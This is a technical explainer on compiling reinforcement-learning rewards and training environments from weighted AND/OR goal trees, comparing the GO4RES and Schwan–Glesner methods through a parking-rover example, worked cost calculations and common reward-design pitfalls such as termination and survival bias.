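# Building reinforcement-learning rewards from weighted goal trees with AND and OR nodes

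## What a goal tree is and why rewards are built from one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A goal tree is one way to design the formula that calculates this reward. The root of the tree is the overall objective, and branches split it into subgoals until every goal at the tips, the leaves, is something a sensor or simulator can measure. A fixed procedure then combines these measurements, level by level, into the reward. An AND node marks a goal that needs all of its subgoals, an OR node marks a goal that any one of its subgoals can meet, and the weight on each branch sets how much that subgoal counts.

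Goal trees come from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system should do. They have only recently been used to build rewards, and little has been written about this.

### A rover learning to park

*GO4RES*, a 2026 paper by Chan, Zilberman and Cheng from Michigan State University, uses a rover that has to park itself as its running example. This section uses the same example to explain the basic terms.

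The agent is the program that controls the rover. The state is the rover's situation at a given moment: its position, its heading, and the distance its sensors measure to the nearest object. When the agent picks an action, such as steering left or braking, the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the rule that gives an action for each state, and training adjusts the policy. The environment is everything outside the agent, including the rules for giving rewards.

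One attempt at parking is an episode. It might end when the rover is in the bay, when it crashes or when time runs out. Training aims at the highest return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole episode, so a poor reward now can be worth accepting for better ones later. Schwan and Glesner, in *Iterative Environment Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Goal-Oriented Specification*, use the standard form:

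R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for reaching the bay adds about 0.82 to the return if it comes after 20 steps and about 0.37 if it comes after 100. Discounting therefore favors reaching the bay sooner, even if the reward includes no term for speed. With γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes.

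The simplest reward for this task is 1 on parking and 0 otherwise, which is easy to read and matches the objective exactly. But an untrained rover, moving more or less at random, may never reach the bay, so every attempt gets 0 and there is nothing to learn from. Schwan and Glesner give this as the standard weakness of a sparse reward, one that is nonzero only on success. The usual remedy is to reward progress as well, such as getting closer to the bay, lining up with the markings and keeping off the bumper, but these additions make the reward formula longer.

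### The trouble with hand-written rewards

Many of them grow into weighted sums. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that have language models write and revise reward code, finds that most of the resulting functions take this form and that later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients. A weighted sum sounds harmless enough. But here, in shortened notation, is just the collision term from the rover's reward:

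(3/5.5) × [½ × min(0.3 × (1 − lidar), 1 − radar) + ½ × bumper]

The names lidar and radar stand for the distance each sensor measures to the nearest object, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and bumper stands for the pressure on the bumper. A newcomer to the code can't tell from the formula what each coefficient means. The 3 expresses a priority for safety. Chan and colleagues suggest that the 0.3 could express low trust in the lidar, which works badly in fog. The 5.5 is just the total of four weights, three of which belong to other parts of the formula.

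Such a formula is also awkward to extend. If the developers add a fifth top-level objective with a weight of 1, they have to change 5.5 to 6.5 in four places, and the share of collision avoidance falls from about 55% to about 46% even though they never decided that safety should matter less. Chan and colleagues note more generally that new terms require careful low-level editing to avoid upsetting the balance of the old ones.

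It is also hard to trace a reward term back to its purpose. If the trained rover parks neatly but scrapes past its neighbours, someone has to work out which term is responsible and what it was for, and that information is usually recorded in separate documentation, if at all. The consequences can be serious. In one simulated care task in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

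This helps explain why, according to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), reward design is still done mostly by experts, and even they work by trial and error.

Chan and colleagues concede that a skilled developer could write the same rover formula by hand. An agent trained on either version would receive identical rewards and learn the same things. The case for GO4RES is therefore that the tree helps people see what each term is for and lets them change a weight on a diagram and regenerate the code. Schwan and Glesner also use trees to help the agent learn. In their method, splitting a goal into subgoals gives the agent more opportunities for reward, which eases the problem of the rover that never finds the bay.

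### Goal models and KAOS

Requirements engineers drew goal trees for years before anyone compiled one into a reward. Van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, defines a goal as an objective the system under consideration should achieve. Goals range from the strategic, such as serving more passengers, to the technical, such as delivering an acceleration command on time. Engineers move down the tree by asking how a goal could be met, which is called refinement, and move up by asking why the goal matters.

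Van Lamsweerde uses a real example, the train control system for San Francisco's BART network. One goal in the source document is to keep each train far enough behind the train ahead to avoid hitting it if it stops suddenly. Asking why this goal matters leads to the higher-level goal of avoiding collisions, which the document had left implicit, and asking how to achieve it leads to three more concrete subgoals.

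KAOS, the notation that GO4RES adapts, grew out of a collaboration between the University of Oregon and the University of Louvain in 1990. Respect-IT's *A KAOS Tutorial* (2007) uses an elevator to show what refinement must accomplish. "The elevator eventually takes the passenger to the requested floor" is a goal, but "eventually" makes it too vague to be a requirement. A better candidate is that the first elevator to pass the floor in the right direction stops there unless it is full, though another entry must define "full".

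In KAOS, refinement stops once a single agent can take responsibility for a goal. An agent here is any person, device or piece of software with a role to play, and it need not learn anything. GO4RES needs a number from every leaf, so it keeps refining until some component of the system can measure how well the goal is being met. A goal can pass the KAOS test and fail this one, as when a driver is responsible for a comfortable ride but no sensor measures comfort.

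In van Lamsweerde's account, an AND-refinement links a parent goal to subgoals that are together enough to satisfy it, and an OR-refinement links it to alternatives, any one of which is enough. Chan and colleagues word the AND case a little more strictly, making every subgoal necessary for the parent. For the rover, "park in an open spot" is an AND goal with two subgoals, being aligned with the markings and being centred in the bay, so a rover that is centred but crooked has not met it.

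OR is the inclusive "or" of logic. In *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, Chopra (2012) explains that a goal with two OR subgoals is met by achieving the first alone, the second alone, or both. In Chopra's account, the engineer chooses among these outcomes before building anything, and the finished system is held to that choice. But in a reward, the alternatives stay open throughout training, because the formula evaluates the OR node again each time it computes a reward.

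A bigger mismatch is that Chopra treats a requirement as either satisfied or violated, whereas a learning agent needs to know when it is getting closer to its goal. Requirements engineering does have ways to represent partial satisfaction. Van Lamsweerde describes soft goals, such as low cost, which have no clear-cut test for being met, and weaker links through which a subgoal partly helps or hinders its parent. The weighted sum that reward trees use at AND nodes looks closer to these partial contributions than to a strict AND.

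### Costs and scores

By default, GO4RES minimises the reward at the root, even though the word "reward" suggests something to maximise. The collision term above, for example, increases with pressure on the bumper. To interpret a number, readers first need to know its direction, meaning whether it is a cost (lower is better) or a score (higher is better).

Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, explain that control theory usually minimises a cost, because it aims to bring a system to a target state where the cost is zero, while reinforcement learning maximises a reward. They therefore define the reward as the negative of the cost. GO4RES also notes that minimising a function is equivalent to maximising its negation. Without this change of sign, ordinary reinforcement-learning software would use the rover's formula to train the rover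 to press against obstacles and take as long as possible.

Changing the sign of the cost is safe, but subtracting the cost from 1 to keep the result between 0 and 1 can change what the agent learns if it is done to the whole reward. GO4RES does this subtraction at individual leaves, to turn a quantity that should be large into a cost. Suppose there are two policies and no discounting. The first parks in 10 steps at a cost of 0.5 per step, and the episode ends. The second idles at a safe distance for 100 steps, at a cost of 0.3 per step, until time runs out.

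| Policy | Total cost | Return with reward = −cost | Return with reward = 1 − cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks in 10 steps | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Idles for 100 steps | 30 | −30 | 70 |

Parking still wins with the sign changed, but idling wins by a wide margin with the subtraction, because every extra step adds an extra 1 to the reward. If all episodes had the same length, that bonus would be the same for every policy and would not affect which one wins. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which minimising cost and maximising reward are equivalent, and conditions under which discounting makes an agent fail to reach its goal.

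Whether lower or higher numbers are better also determines what taking the minimum does at an OR node. The minimum selects the subgoal that is doing best if the numbers are costs, but the one doing worst if they are scores. GO4RES calls the numbers at its leaves utility values, which doesn't make the direction clear, because people normally want more utility, yet one of these values is the rover's distance from the centre of the bay.

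### The two methods

Jambo, Mendonça and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, reviewed 71 studies published from 2021 to 2025 and found no standard way to combine goal models with machine learning. Two lines of work come closest to a full method for building rewards.

GO4RES takes in a goal tree with AND and OR nodes, a snippet of measuring code for each leaf, a weight for each branch (1 unless the developer changes it) and, for each OR node, a choice between minimum and maximum. It works from the leaves up to produce a single formula. Chan and colleagues demonstrate this on the rover. In a second demonstration, they take an existing formula, which earlier researchers had used to evolve an antenna for a NASA mission, and reconstruct a goal tree that yields the same expression. These demonstrations show that the construction can be carried out, but not that it leads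 to better behaviour, since the paper reports no results from a trained agent. It also leaves the formal definition of the language, including exactly how values combine, to a forthcoming paper, which does not seem to have appeared as of early December 2026. Until it does, readers have to rely on the worked examples to resolve doubtful cases.

The other line comes from the Technical University of Berlin. *A Goal-Oriented Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the idea of specifying an agent's task as a tree of goals, but it gave no exact rules for turning the tree into something trainable. Schwan and Glesner supplied those rules in 2025. In their method, each leaf is a region of the state space, such as "within 15 degrees of upright and turning slowly" for a pendulum that the agent must balance. Developers can attach a distance measure that guides the agent towards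 the region, or a safety constraint with a limit on violations. The output is a complete training environment, which defines what the agent observes, when an episode ends, and the reward, which is a score to be maximised. Schwan and Glesner trained agents on four standard control tasks, and in three of them the agents learned the goals consistently once the weights had been tuned by hand. They define only AND for combining subgoals, so neither line of work has yet reported an agent trained on a tree with an OR node.

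## Turning the objective into subgoals that can be measured

In both methods, a person first draws the tree. GO4RES then automatically converts the tree into a formula, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a domain expert still has to identify the top-level goals, weigh them against each other and decide how to split them into subgoals. Any mistake at this stage ends up in the reward.

### From the root goal to the leaves

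The developer first writes the root goal in ordinary language, such as "park the rover autonomously", and then separates what the system must do from how well it must do it. Requirements engineers call these functional and non-functional goals. Chan and colleagues give "drive to the destination" as a functional goal and "drive as safely as possible" as a non-functional one.

The boundary between functional and non-functional goals is blurry. GO4RES treats avoiding collisions as functional, while van Lamsweerde lists safety as a non-functional concern, alongside security and performance. The label doesn't affect the reward, because the formula doesn't use it. The distinction is still useful as a reminder, because a developer who has listed only tasks has probably forgotten about time, comfort or wear. It can also suggest how to group goals. In the antenna example, Chan and colleagues first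 draw five goals side by side. They then group the three about signal reflection under one functional goal and the two about gain under one non-functional goal, so that a developer can shift the balance between the groups by changing a single weight.

Next, the developer refines each branch by asking how its goal could be met. For instance, once the developer has split parking into alignment and centring, the alignment branch needs no further refinement, because a side camera can measure the rover's angle to the painted lines.

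Developers can identify goals from the bottom up as well as from the top down, although van Lamsweerde says this is commonly misunderstood. A developer might start with the bumper sensor, ask why it matters, arrive at collision avoidance, and only then notice that near misses matter too. Van Lamsweerde also suggests finding goals by listing the current system's problems and negating each one, or by searching documents for phrases such as "in order to".

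Since the agent needs the reward only during training, the sensor or simulator variable that scores a leaf doesn't have to exist on the finished product. A simulator can supply the rover's exact position even if the real rover will have only GPS. Sometimes the developer has to calculate the variable from others. Acrobot, one of the control tasks that Schwan and Glesner used, is a two-link arm that has to swing its free end up to a certain height. The simulator outputs the joint angles but not the height, so they computed the height from the angles and wrote the goal as a range of heights.

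### The rover's eleven goals

In GO4RES, the rover's root goal (G1) has four subgoals: park in an open spot (G2), avoid collisions (G3), finish as soon as possible (G4) and find a spot with enough space for disabled parking (G5). A clock can measure G4 and the lidar (a laser range sensor) can measure G5, so these two are already leaves.

G2 splits into being aligned with the markings (G6) and being centred in the spot (G7). G3 splits into keeping away from objects (G8) and not hitting them (G9). G8 is the only OR node in the tree. Its two subgoals are keeping away from surrounding objects (G10) and from objects in front (G11). That makes seven leaves:

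| Leaf | Component | Measurement | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| G4 | Clock | Time since the start | Low |
| G5 | Lidar | Number of vehicles near the target spot | Low |
| G6 | Side camera | Angle to the painted lines | Low |
| G7 | GPS | Distance to the centre of the spot | Low |
| G9 | Bumper sensor | Pressure | Low |
| G10 | Lidar | Distance to the nearest object | High |
| G11 | Radar | Distance to the nearest object | High |

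Closeness and contact have separate leaves, although the bumper sensor alone could have detected collisions. A developer training the rover for a crowded car park can therefore let it pass close to cars and still penalise contact more heavily, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

### Continuous leaves and region leaves

A leaf in GO4RES is a continuous function, u = f(v), where v describes the state of the system and u is a number from 0 to 1. The rover gets a new value at every step, and the value changes gradually as the rover approaches the centre of the bay.

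With Schwan and Glesner's region leaves, the agent gets a reward only when it crosses the boundary:

- +1 if it was outside the region and is now inside
- −1 if it was inside and is now outside
- 0 otherwise

The −1 penalty for leaving a leaf's region is needed because entering the region doesn't end the episode. The agent may have other leaves still to reach, and only meeting the root goal ends the episode in success. Without the penalty, a pendulum that swung through the upright position ten times would earn 10, while one that swung up and stayed there would earn 1. With the penalty, each exit cancels the entry before it. Without discounting, a pendulum that starts outside the region earns a total of 1 if it finishes inside and 0 if it finishes outside, however often it crosses. Discounting makes the cancellation slightly imperfect. With γ = 0.99, a pendulum that enters and leaves one step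 later keeps 0.01 of the reward, still far less than it would get for staying.

Van Lamsweerde's classification of goals by their behaviour over time helps the designer choose between a region leaf and a continuous leaf. An achieve goal, such as reaching the bay, requires something to become true at some point, so a region suits it well. An optimise goal, such as finishing as soon as possible, only ranks some behaviours above others. It has no natural region to enter, so a continuous leaf suits it better.

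Maintain and avoid goals, such as never touching another car, have to hold throughout. A region leaf handles these badly because the +1 the rover gets for backing off cancels the −1 it got for touching the car. A continuous leaf for bumper pressure adds a penalty at every step of contact and never cancels it. Schwan and Glesner instead use a safety constraint for such goals, which gives a penalty of −1 for each violation and ends the episode once the agent has used up its allowed violations.

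A region also gives a clear test of success, which a continuous leaf doesn't. If the rover's distance from the centre is 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, someone still has to decide whether it counts as parked. The difficulty with regions is choosing their boundaries. Schwan and Glesner trained agents on each task's original reward, looked at the states in which their episodes ended, and drew the regions so that a successful agent would reliably finish inside. For a new task with no existing reward, developers would have to set the boundaries from their own knowledge.

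Schwan and Glesner's optional distance measure combines some features of both. It rewards the reduction in distance at each step, whereas a GO4RES leaf adds a penalty for the remaining distance. Suppose the rover starts 5 metres away and approaches at constant speed, with a scale that runs to 10 metres and no discounting. The distance measure gives a total reward of 0.5 whether the rover takes 10 steps or 20. The GO4RES leaf's penalties total 2.25 over 10 steps and 4.75 over 20, so the leaf penalises slowness even though its stated goal is only about position.

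### Scaling the measurements

GO4RES scales every leaf to between 0 and 1 so that quantities with large units don't dominate the reward. For a measurement x and a range from *low* to *high*, the simplest formula is:

u = (x − low) / (high − low)

Chan and colleagues give no ranges for the rover, although the choice matters a lot. Driving one metre closer reduces the scaled distance by 0.1 on a 10-metre range but by only 0.01 on a 100-metre range, so widening the range weakens the leaf much as lowering its weight would.

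A range can also be too narrow. At 15 metres, the formula gives 1.5 on a 10-metre range, and developers usually clip values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. But then 15 metres and 11 metres both score 1, so the rover gets no credit for driving from 15 metres to 11. The range should therefore cover the distances at which the rover starts. If that makes the last half metre count for too little, the developer could add another leaf with a short range for the final positioning.

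Higher values of G10 and G11 are better, so GO4RES turns them into costs with the complement, 1 − u. On a 10-metre range, an object 2 metres away has a cost of 0.8 and an object 8 metres away has a cost of 0.2. Using −u would also reverse the direction, but it would give steps in open space a negative cost, which would bring back the incentive to idle.

The range can change what the goal means. For G10, Chan and colleagues write in one place that the rover "maintains a minimal distance to surrounding objects" and in another that it "maximizes distance" to them. With a 10-metre range, the leaf matches the second wording, so a rover parked between two cars is still penalized for being near them. With a half-metre range and clipping, the penalty drops to 0 once the nearest object is half a metre away, which is presumably what the first wording means.

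The antenna example doesn't follow the 0 to 1 rule. Its formula raises one term to the fifth power to penalise bad antennas heavily, which works only because the term can exceed 1. The fifth power of 2 is 32, but the fifth power of 0.5 is about 0.03, so on a 0 to 1 scale the exponent would shrink the penalty.

### How leaves go wrong

Some measurements are poor stand-ins for their goals. Schwan and Glesner found this in MountainCar, a task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gather speed. When they guided the car by its horizontal distance to the goal, the agents consistently learned to stand still at the bottom, because backing away would have reduced their reward. In the main experiments, they applied the distance measure to the car's velocity instead.

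Some of the rover's leaves also look doubtful. G5 is about space, but its leaf counts vehicles, so a wide bay between two cars scores worse than a narrow one between two pillars. If the target spot and the parked cars don't change during an episode, the rover can't affect the count, and the leaf just adds the same penalty at every step.

The clock leaf measures the time since the start, and the rover receives that amount as a penalty at every step. On a 100-step range, parking in 10 steps gives a total penalty of 0.55 before weighting, and parking in 20 steps gives 2.1, almost four times as much. With a constant penalty per step, the total would grow in proportion to time, which may be closer to what the developer had in mind.

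Every leaf also depends on an accurate sensor. Van Lamsweerde describes accuracy goals, which require the software's data to match the world, and warns that engineers often overlook them. If the GPS is off by a metre, G7 rewards parking a metre off centre.

Missing subgoals are harder to spot because there is no faulty code to find. For example, none of the rover's seven leaves measures speed, so a rover rolling straight through the bay scores perfectly on alignment and centring as it passes the middle. Schwan and Glesner's trees for the pendulum and for a lunar lander both include a leaf for low velocity.

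*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) treats missing attributes as a warning sign in a reward function and suggests comparing the function with a list of what matters in the domain. The problem appears to persist when language models write the reward. According to Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), systems such as Eureka, which has a language model write and revise reward code, rely on coarse feedback such as the success rate. The resulting policies reach the final goal but often follow the instructions poorly. For example, if the instruction is to push a package while staying in contact with it, measuring only delivery doesn't show whether the policy maintained contact.

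Requirements engineering has techniques for finding such gaps. Van Lamsweerde describes libraries of proven refinement patterns that an engineer can check a proposed split against. Suppose a train has to move from one block of track to the next. Two subgoals come to mind: the signal eventually turns to "go", and a train facing a "go" signal moves on. The pattern includes a third, that the train waits in its block until it moves to the next one. Without it, nothing guarantees that the train is still there when the signal changes. Another technique is to look for obstacles, which are conditions under which a goal would fail, and to add or weaken goals in response. For the rover, the obstacles might include fog, faded markings or a shopping trolley too low for the radar.

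Writing goals instead of formulas doesn't seem to prevent omissions by itself. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) reports a user study of how well people specify objectives as goals and as reward functions, including how prone they are to specify too much or too little. Participants strongly preferred goals, but even the non-experts were equally capable with reward functions. The study compared goals with rewards in general, so it doesn't show whether a goal tree would have helped.

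The opposite mistake is to count something twice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a reward function that penalises both collisions and repair costs. Since most collisions lead to repairs, the real penalty for a collision is larger than either term alone. The remedy is to give the shared part its own term or keep it in only one of the existing terms.

In the rover's tree, a car next to the target spot raises the cost of G5 and, once the rover is near, can also raise the cost of G10. G10 and G11 overlap too, since an object straight ahead may show up on both the lidar and the radar, but this is less of a problem because their parent is an OR node, which passes on only one of the two values.

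Lastly, some goals are nearly impossible to write in terms of the available data. A region leaf needs variables with a meaning, such as an angle or a speed, and a developer can't realistically write "aligned with the markings" as a set of ranges for thousands of pixels. Schwan and Glesner name this as a limitation of their method. In GO4RES, the leaf for G6 avoids pixel ranges by calling a function that returns the angle to the detected lines. That function requires a whole vision system, and the developer has to decide what it should return when it finds no lines.

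Another option in simulation is to let the agent and the reward use different data. In *Goal Modelling for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Leung, Shen and colleagues trained agents that received images as input. In one task, the agent had to visit a blue and a yellow marker, in either order, before going to a green one. The developers supplied a labelling function that turned each state into coordinates and a record of the markers reached so far, which the program used to check the subgoals. The agents also received the coordinates as input. Their method trains one policy to choose subgoals and another to pursue them, whereas GO4RES would compile a single reward, but a labelling function could work equally well with a reward tree. Outside a simulator, developers would need a way to measure the coordinates.

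### Goal models that also generate the simulator

GO4RES takes the rover's world as given and supplies only the reward. In *Towards Goal-based Generation of Reinforcement Learning Domain Simulations*, Liaskos, Khan and colleagues (2022) use goal models to generate the world as well. They start from iStar, a notation for modelling the goals of people and organisations, and add probabilities. The leaves of their trees are tasks that the agent can carry out, not measurements. In their example of a researcher organising a trip, an application for authorisation has an 80% chance of going smoothly, a 15% chance of going in with critical errors and a 5% chance of not going in. A translation step turns the diagram into a formal specification, which a program uses to simulate the outcome of each action.

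*Model-Driven Design and Generation of Training Simulators for Reinforcement Learning*, by Liaskos, Khan and colleagues, describes a fuller version called iStar-RL. In one example, a furniture maker can buy material at home or abroad and then build in-house or subcontract. The AND and OR links determine which combinations of tasks complete an order. The reward comes from a separate hierarchy of qualities, such as reputation. Domestic material arriving on time adds 1 to reputation, poor workmanship subtracts 1, and a foreign order that never arrives subtracts 5.

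Liaskos and colleagues trained agents on these models with three standard algorithms. They report that the agents came close to the best possible reward in all cases, but on a version of the furniture model with continuous states, one algorithm reached 0.472 and another only 0.048. The OR nodes in these trees limit the agent's actions. Once the agent has tried one alternative, it cannot try the others in that run. The reward does not use a minimum or maximum.

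The approach looks most useful for business processes, which seldom have an existing physics simulator. However, the developer has to estimate how likely each outcome is, and Liaskos and colleagues caution in their 2022 paper that the suitability of the learned policy depends on the accuracy of those estimates. If foreign deliveries fail more often than the model assumes, the agent may learn to order from the wrong supplier.

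## Compiling the tree into one reward

Once every leaf returns a number, a short program can produce the reward formula, because the developer has already set the weights and marked each OR node as a minimum or a maximum.

### From the leaves to the root

GO4RES uses a post-order traversal, which means that the program visits every child before its parent. For the rover, this gives the order G6, G7, G2, G10, G11, G8, G9, G3, G4, G5, G1. When the program reaches a goal, it already has a finished expression for each subgoal and only has to join them. Chan and colleagues describe the rules in prose. As pseudocode, they look roughly like this:

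```
compile(node):
    if node is a leaf:
        if lower is better:  return u
        otherwise:           return 1 − u

    for each child i:
        xᵢ = compile(child i)
        wᵢ = weight on the edge to child i

    if node is AND:  return (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)
    if node is OR:   return min(w₁x₁, …, wₙxₙ), or max if so marked
```

Here u is the output of the leaf's measuring code, scaled to between 0 and 1, and the root is a cost. The program runs once, before training, and returns a formula that the environment evaluates at every step.

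AND and OR nodes use weights differently. An AND node divides by the sum of its weights, so only their ratios matter, and weights of 1 and 3 have the same effect as weights of 2 and 6. An OR node multiplies each child's cost by its raw weight without normalizing. Doubling all the weights at an OR node therefore doubles its value, and a weight above 1 can push the value outside the 0 to 1 range. The weights also affect which child sets the node's value. If two children have costs of 0.5 and 0.4 and weights of 0.3 and 1, the weighted costs are 0.15 and 0.4, and the node takes the minimum, 0.15, from the child with the higher unweighted cost.

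The antenna example doesn't follow the AND rule, because its formula adds the terms without dividing. With all five goals side by side, this doesn't affect which antenna scores highest, since dividing by 5 would scale every score equally. But if the goals are split into two groups, the stated rule gives each of the three reflection terms a weight of ½ × ⅓ = 1/6 and each of the two gain terms ½ × ½ = 1/4. Each gain term would then count 1.5 times as much as each reflection term, even though the goals are the same. Chan and colleagues present the grouped formula as equivalent to the original, which is true only if the program skips the division. A developer who does divide can restore the balance by giving the groups weights of 3 and 2, so that every term gets 1/5.

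### The rover's cost at one moment

For the rover, the program returns:

```
cost = (1/5.5)   × [½ × angle + ½ × distance]
     + (3/5.5)   × [½ × min(0.3 × (1 − lidar), 1 − radar) + ½ × bumper]
     + (1/5.5)   × time
     + (0.5/5.5) × vehicles
```

The lines correspond to G2, G3, G4 and G5, whose weights of 1, 3, 1 and 0.5 add up to 5.5. The names are short for the seven measurements. In the published version, the formula calls the sensors directly, so the scaling has to happen inside those calls. If the clock returned unscaled seconds, the time term would reach about 5.5 after half a minute, almost nine times the maximum total of all the other terms.

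Suppose the rover is partway into the bay, with an angle of 0.2, a distance to the centre of 0.4, a lidar distance of 0.5, a radar distance of 0.05, no pressure on the bumper, an elapsed time of 0.3 and a vehicle count of 0.1. Working upwards:

- G2 = ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.30
- G8 = min(0.3 × 0.5, 0.95) = 0.15
- G3 = ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0 = 0.075
- G1 = (1 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.075 + 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 5.5 = 0.875 / 5.5 ≈ 0.159

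Software that maximises rewards would receive −0.159 for this step. The radar has detected something very close in front of the rover, but this does not affect the result because the lidar term is smaller, so a minimum may not suit this goal.

### Effective weights

The weights on the diagram are local, so each one sets a subgoal's share of its parent. A leaf's effective weight is its share of the root, which is the product of the normalised weights along the path. This works for the five leaves that have only AND nodes above them. G10 and G11 have no fixed effective weight because the OR node passes on one or the other depending on the state, but their branch has a maximum.

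| Part of the cost | Calculation | Effective weight | Contribution in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision contact (G9) | 3/5.5 × ½ | 0.273 | 0 |
| Time (G4) | 1/5.5 | 0.182 | 0.055 |
| Alignment (G6) | 1/5.5 × ½ | 0.091 | 0.018 |
| Centring (G7) | 1/5.5 × ½ | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| Space for disabled parking (G5) | 0.5/5.5 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| Proximity (G8) | 3/5.5 × ½ × at most 0.3 | at most 0.082 | 0.041 |

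The lidar's weight limits the proximity term. The lidar term can't exceed 0.3, so neither can the minimum, whatever the radar detects. If both edges had a weight of 1, the branch could contribute up to 0.273. The lidar's weight may have been meant to express low trust in that sensor, but it also cuts the largest possible penalty for closeness by 70%.

Collision avoidance has 3 of the 5.5 units of weight on the diagram, or 55%, but only about 44% of the worst-case cost. Contact and proximity together can add at most 0.355 to a root cost that can't exceed 0.809. In the example, collision avoidance supplies only about a quarter of the cost, less than time does. A developer who reads priorities off the diagram could easily miss this, so it would help if the compiler printed a table of these shares along with the formula.

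### Compiling a whole environment

GO4RES compiles only the reward. Schwan and Glesner compile the rest of the training environment from the same tree.

Their algorithm is also depth-first and also finishes the children before the parent, but each node returns a bundle of observations, actions, ending conditions and reward, which they call its requirements. The sensors, the motors and the physics of the world are fixed, and the requirements are the part that an engineer can design. The bundle changes as follows on the way up:

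| Part of the tree | Observations and actions | Episode ends | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | Same for the whole tree | No condition | +1 on entering the region, −1 on leaving |
| AND node | Same as its children | When any child's condition is met | Weighted sum, with equal weights by default |
| Distance measure | No change | No change | Adds a reward for progress |
| Safety constraint | Adds a count of the violations left | When the count reaches 0 | Adds −1 for each violation |
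| Root | No change | Also when the overall goal is met | No change |

Weights that the developer sets by hand go into the AND node's sum as they are, without division by their total.

An AND node passes on every child's ending condition, so a leaf that ended the episode would stop the pendulum as it swung through the top at full speed, before it had met its other goal of turning slowly. Ending at a subgoal can also make an agent ignore what comes next. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) demonstrates this with a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger and drop them off. The taxi gets an extra penalty for each turn, and a larger one with the passenger on board. When rewards after the pickup counted for nothing, the taxi took the route to the passenger with the lowest turn penalty and then needed more turns on the second leg, for a total reward of −8.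 When later rewards counted for a tenth of their value, it found the best route, with a total of −7.7.

The safety constraint also changes the observations, because the agent needs to know how many violations have occurred. Suppose the episode ends the third time the pendulum exceeds a speed limit. The first and third violations can happen at the same position and speed, so an agent that can't see the count can't predict whether a violation will end the episode. Adding the count to the observations restores the Markov property, the usual assumption in reinforcement learning that the current state contains everything needed for such predictions. But all the nodes share the same observations, so adding a constraint to one leaf means updating the whole tree, which is tedious and easy to get wrong by hand.

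Violating a constraint anywhere in the tree can end the episode for every goal in it. According to *CaT* (2024), a paper on training legged robots, ending an episode at any violation can be too conservative and hamper exploration. The paper instead makes the chance of termination proportional to the size of the violation, so the robot can still learn from small ones. A goal-tree compiler could in principle offer this as another kind of annotation.

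The iStar-RL simulators of Liaskos and colleagues also compile the stopping condition from the goal model. An attempt ends when the root goal is met or no further task is possible. For example, if the furniture maker's foreign material never arrives, building can't start and the attempt ends.

### Why the ending belongs in the specification

The end of an episode affects a learning agent only by stopping its rewards. This can be good or bad for the agent, depending on the rewards it would otherwise have received, so the same ending rule can have opposite effects under different reward formulas.

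Suppose the rover's reward is its negated cost, without discounting, and a crash ends the episode. A single step has a cost of at most 0.809, while six more steps of careful parking, at 0.159 each, have a total cost of about 0.95. A rover that still needs six steps would therefore get a higher return by driving into the nearest car, even though collision avoidance has the largest weight in the tree. If the episode continued after the crash, the costs for contact and time would keep accumulating, and crashing would no longer give the higher return. The developer could also keep ending the episode at a crash but add a one-off penalty for crashing that exceeds the cost of finishing the task.

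Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call this termination bias in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They trained agents to imitate an expert in small grid worlds. When every reward was negative and an episode could also end in failure, such as by touching lava, the agents learned poor policies. In simpler worlds, where only reaching the goal ended the episode, agents learned the task from negative rewards that contained no information about the expert, because the rule for ending the episode was enough to define the task. The opposite problem, survival bias, arises when every reward is positive and agents avoid finishing, as with the rover that idles under a reward of 1 − cost.

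With positive rewards, ending an episode at a crash acts as an extra penalty. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) found this with a one-tenth-scale car that learns to drive fast on a real track. After a collision, a separate controller backs the car away from the wall and driving resumes, but standard training methods treat the collision as the end of the episode and ignore all later reward. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 0.5 per step has a discounted total of 50. If recovery takes 40 steps, which is two seconds for this car, ignoring the reward after recovery removes about 33 of the 50. Honda and colleagues call this a hidden collision penalty because it is not in the reward function, and they show that it grows as recovery gets faster. Counting the reward after recovery, together with a second change to stabilise learning, produced faster driving in simulation and on the real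 car.

Schwan and Glesner's region rewards are mostly 0 between crossings, so their agents gain little by ending an episode early, and a penalty of −1 is more likely to be enough to deter a crash. Copying their constraint into GO4RES without changing the size of the penalty could bring back the rover's incentive to crash. This is a good reason to specify the rewards and the conditions that end an episode in the same place.

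Published work often omits the conditions that end an episode. Of ten papers on autonomous driving that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examines closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and time step. The reviewers had to ask the other papers' authors for the missing details. Episodes can also end for reasons other than success, a crash or a timeout. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists driving far above the speed limit, passing the destination, getting stuck in traffic and accumulating too much negative reward. Ending an episode for too much negative reward looks risky when there is a per-step penalty, because it limits how much an agent can lose by behaving badly.

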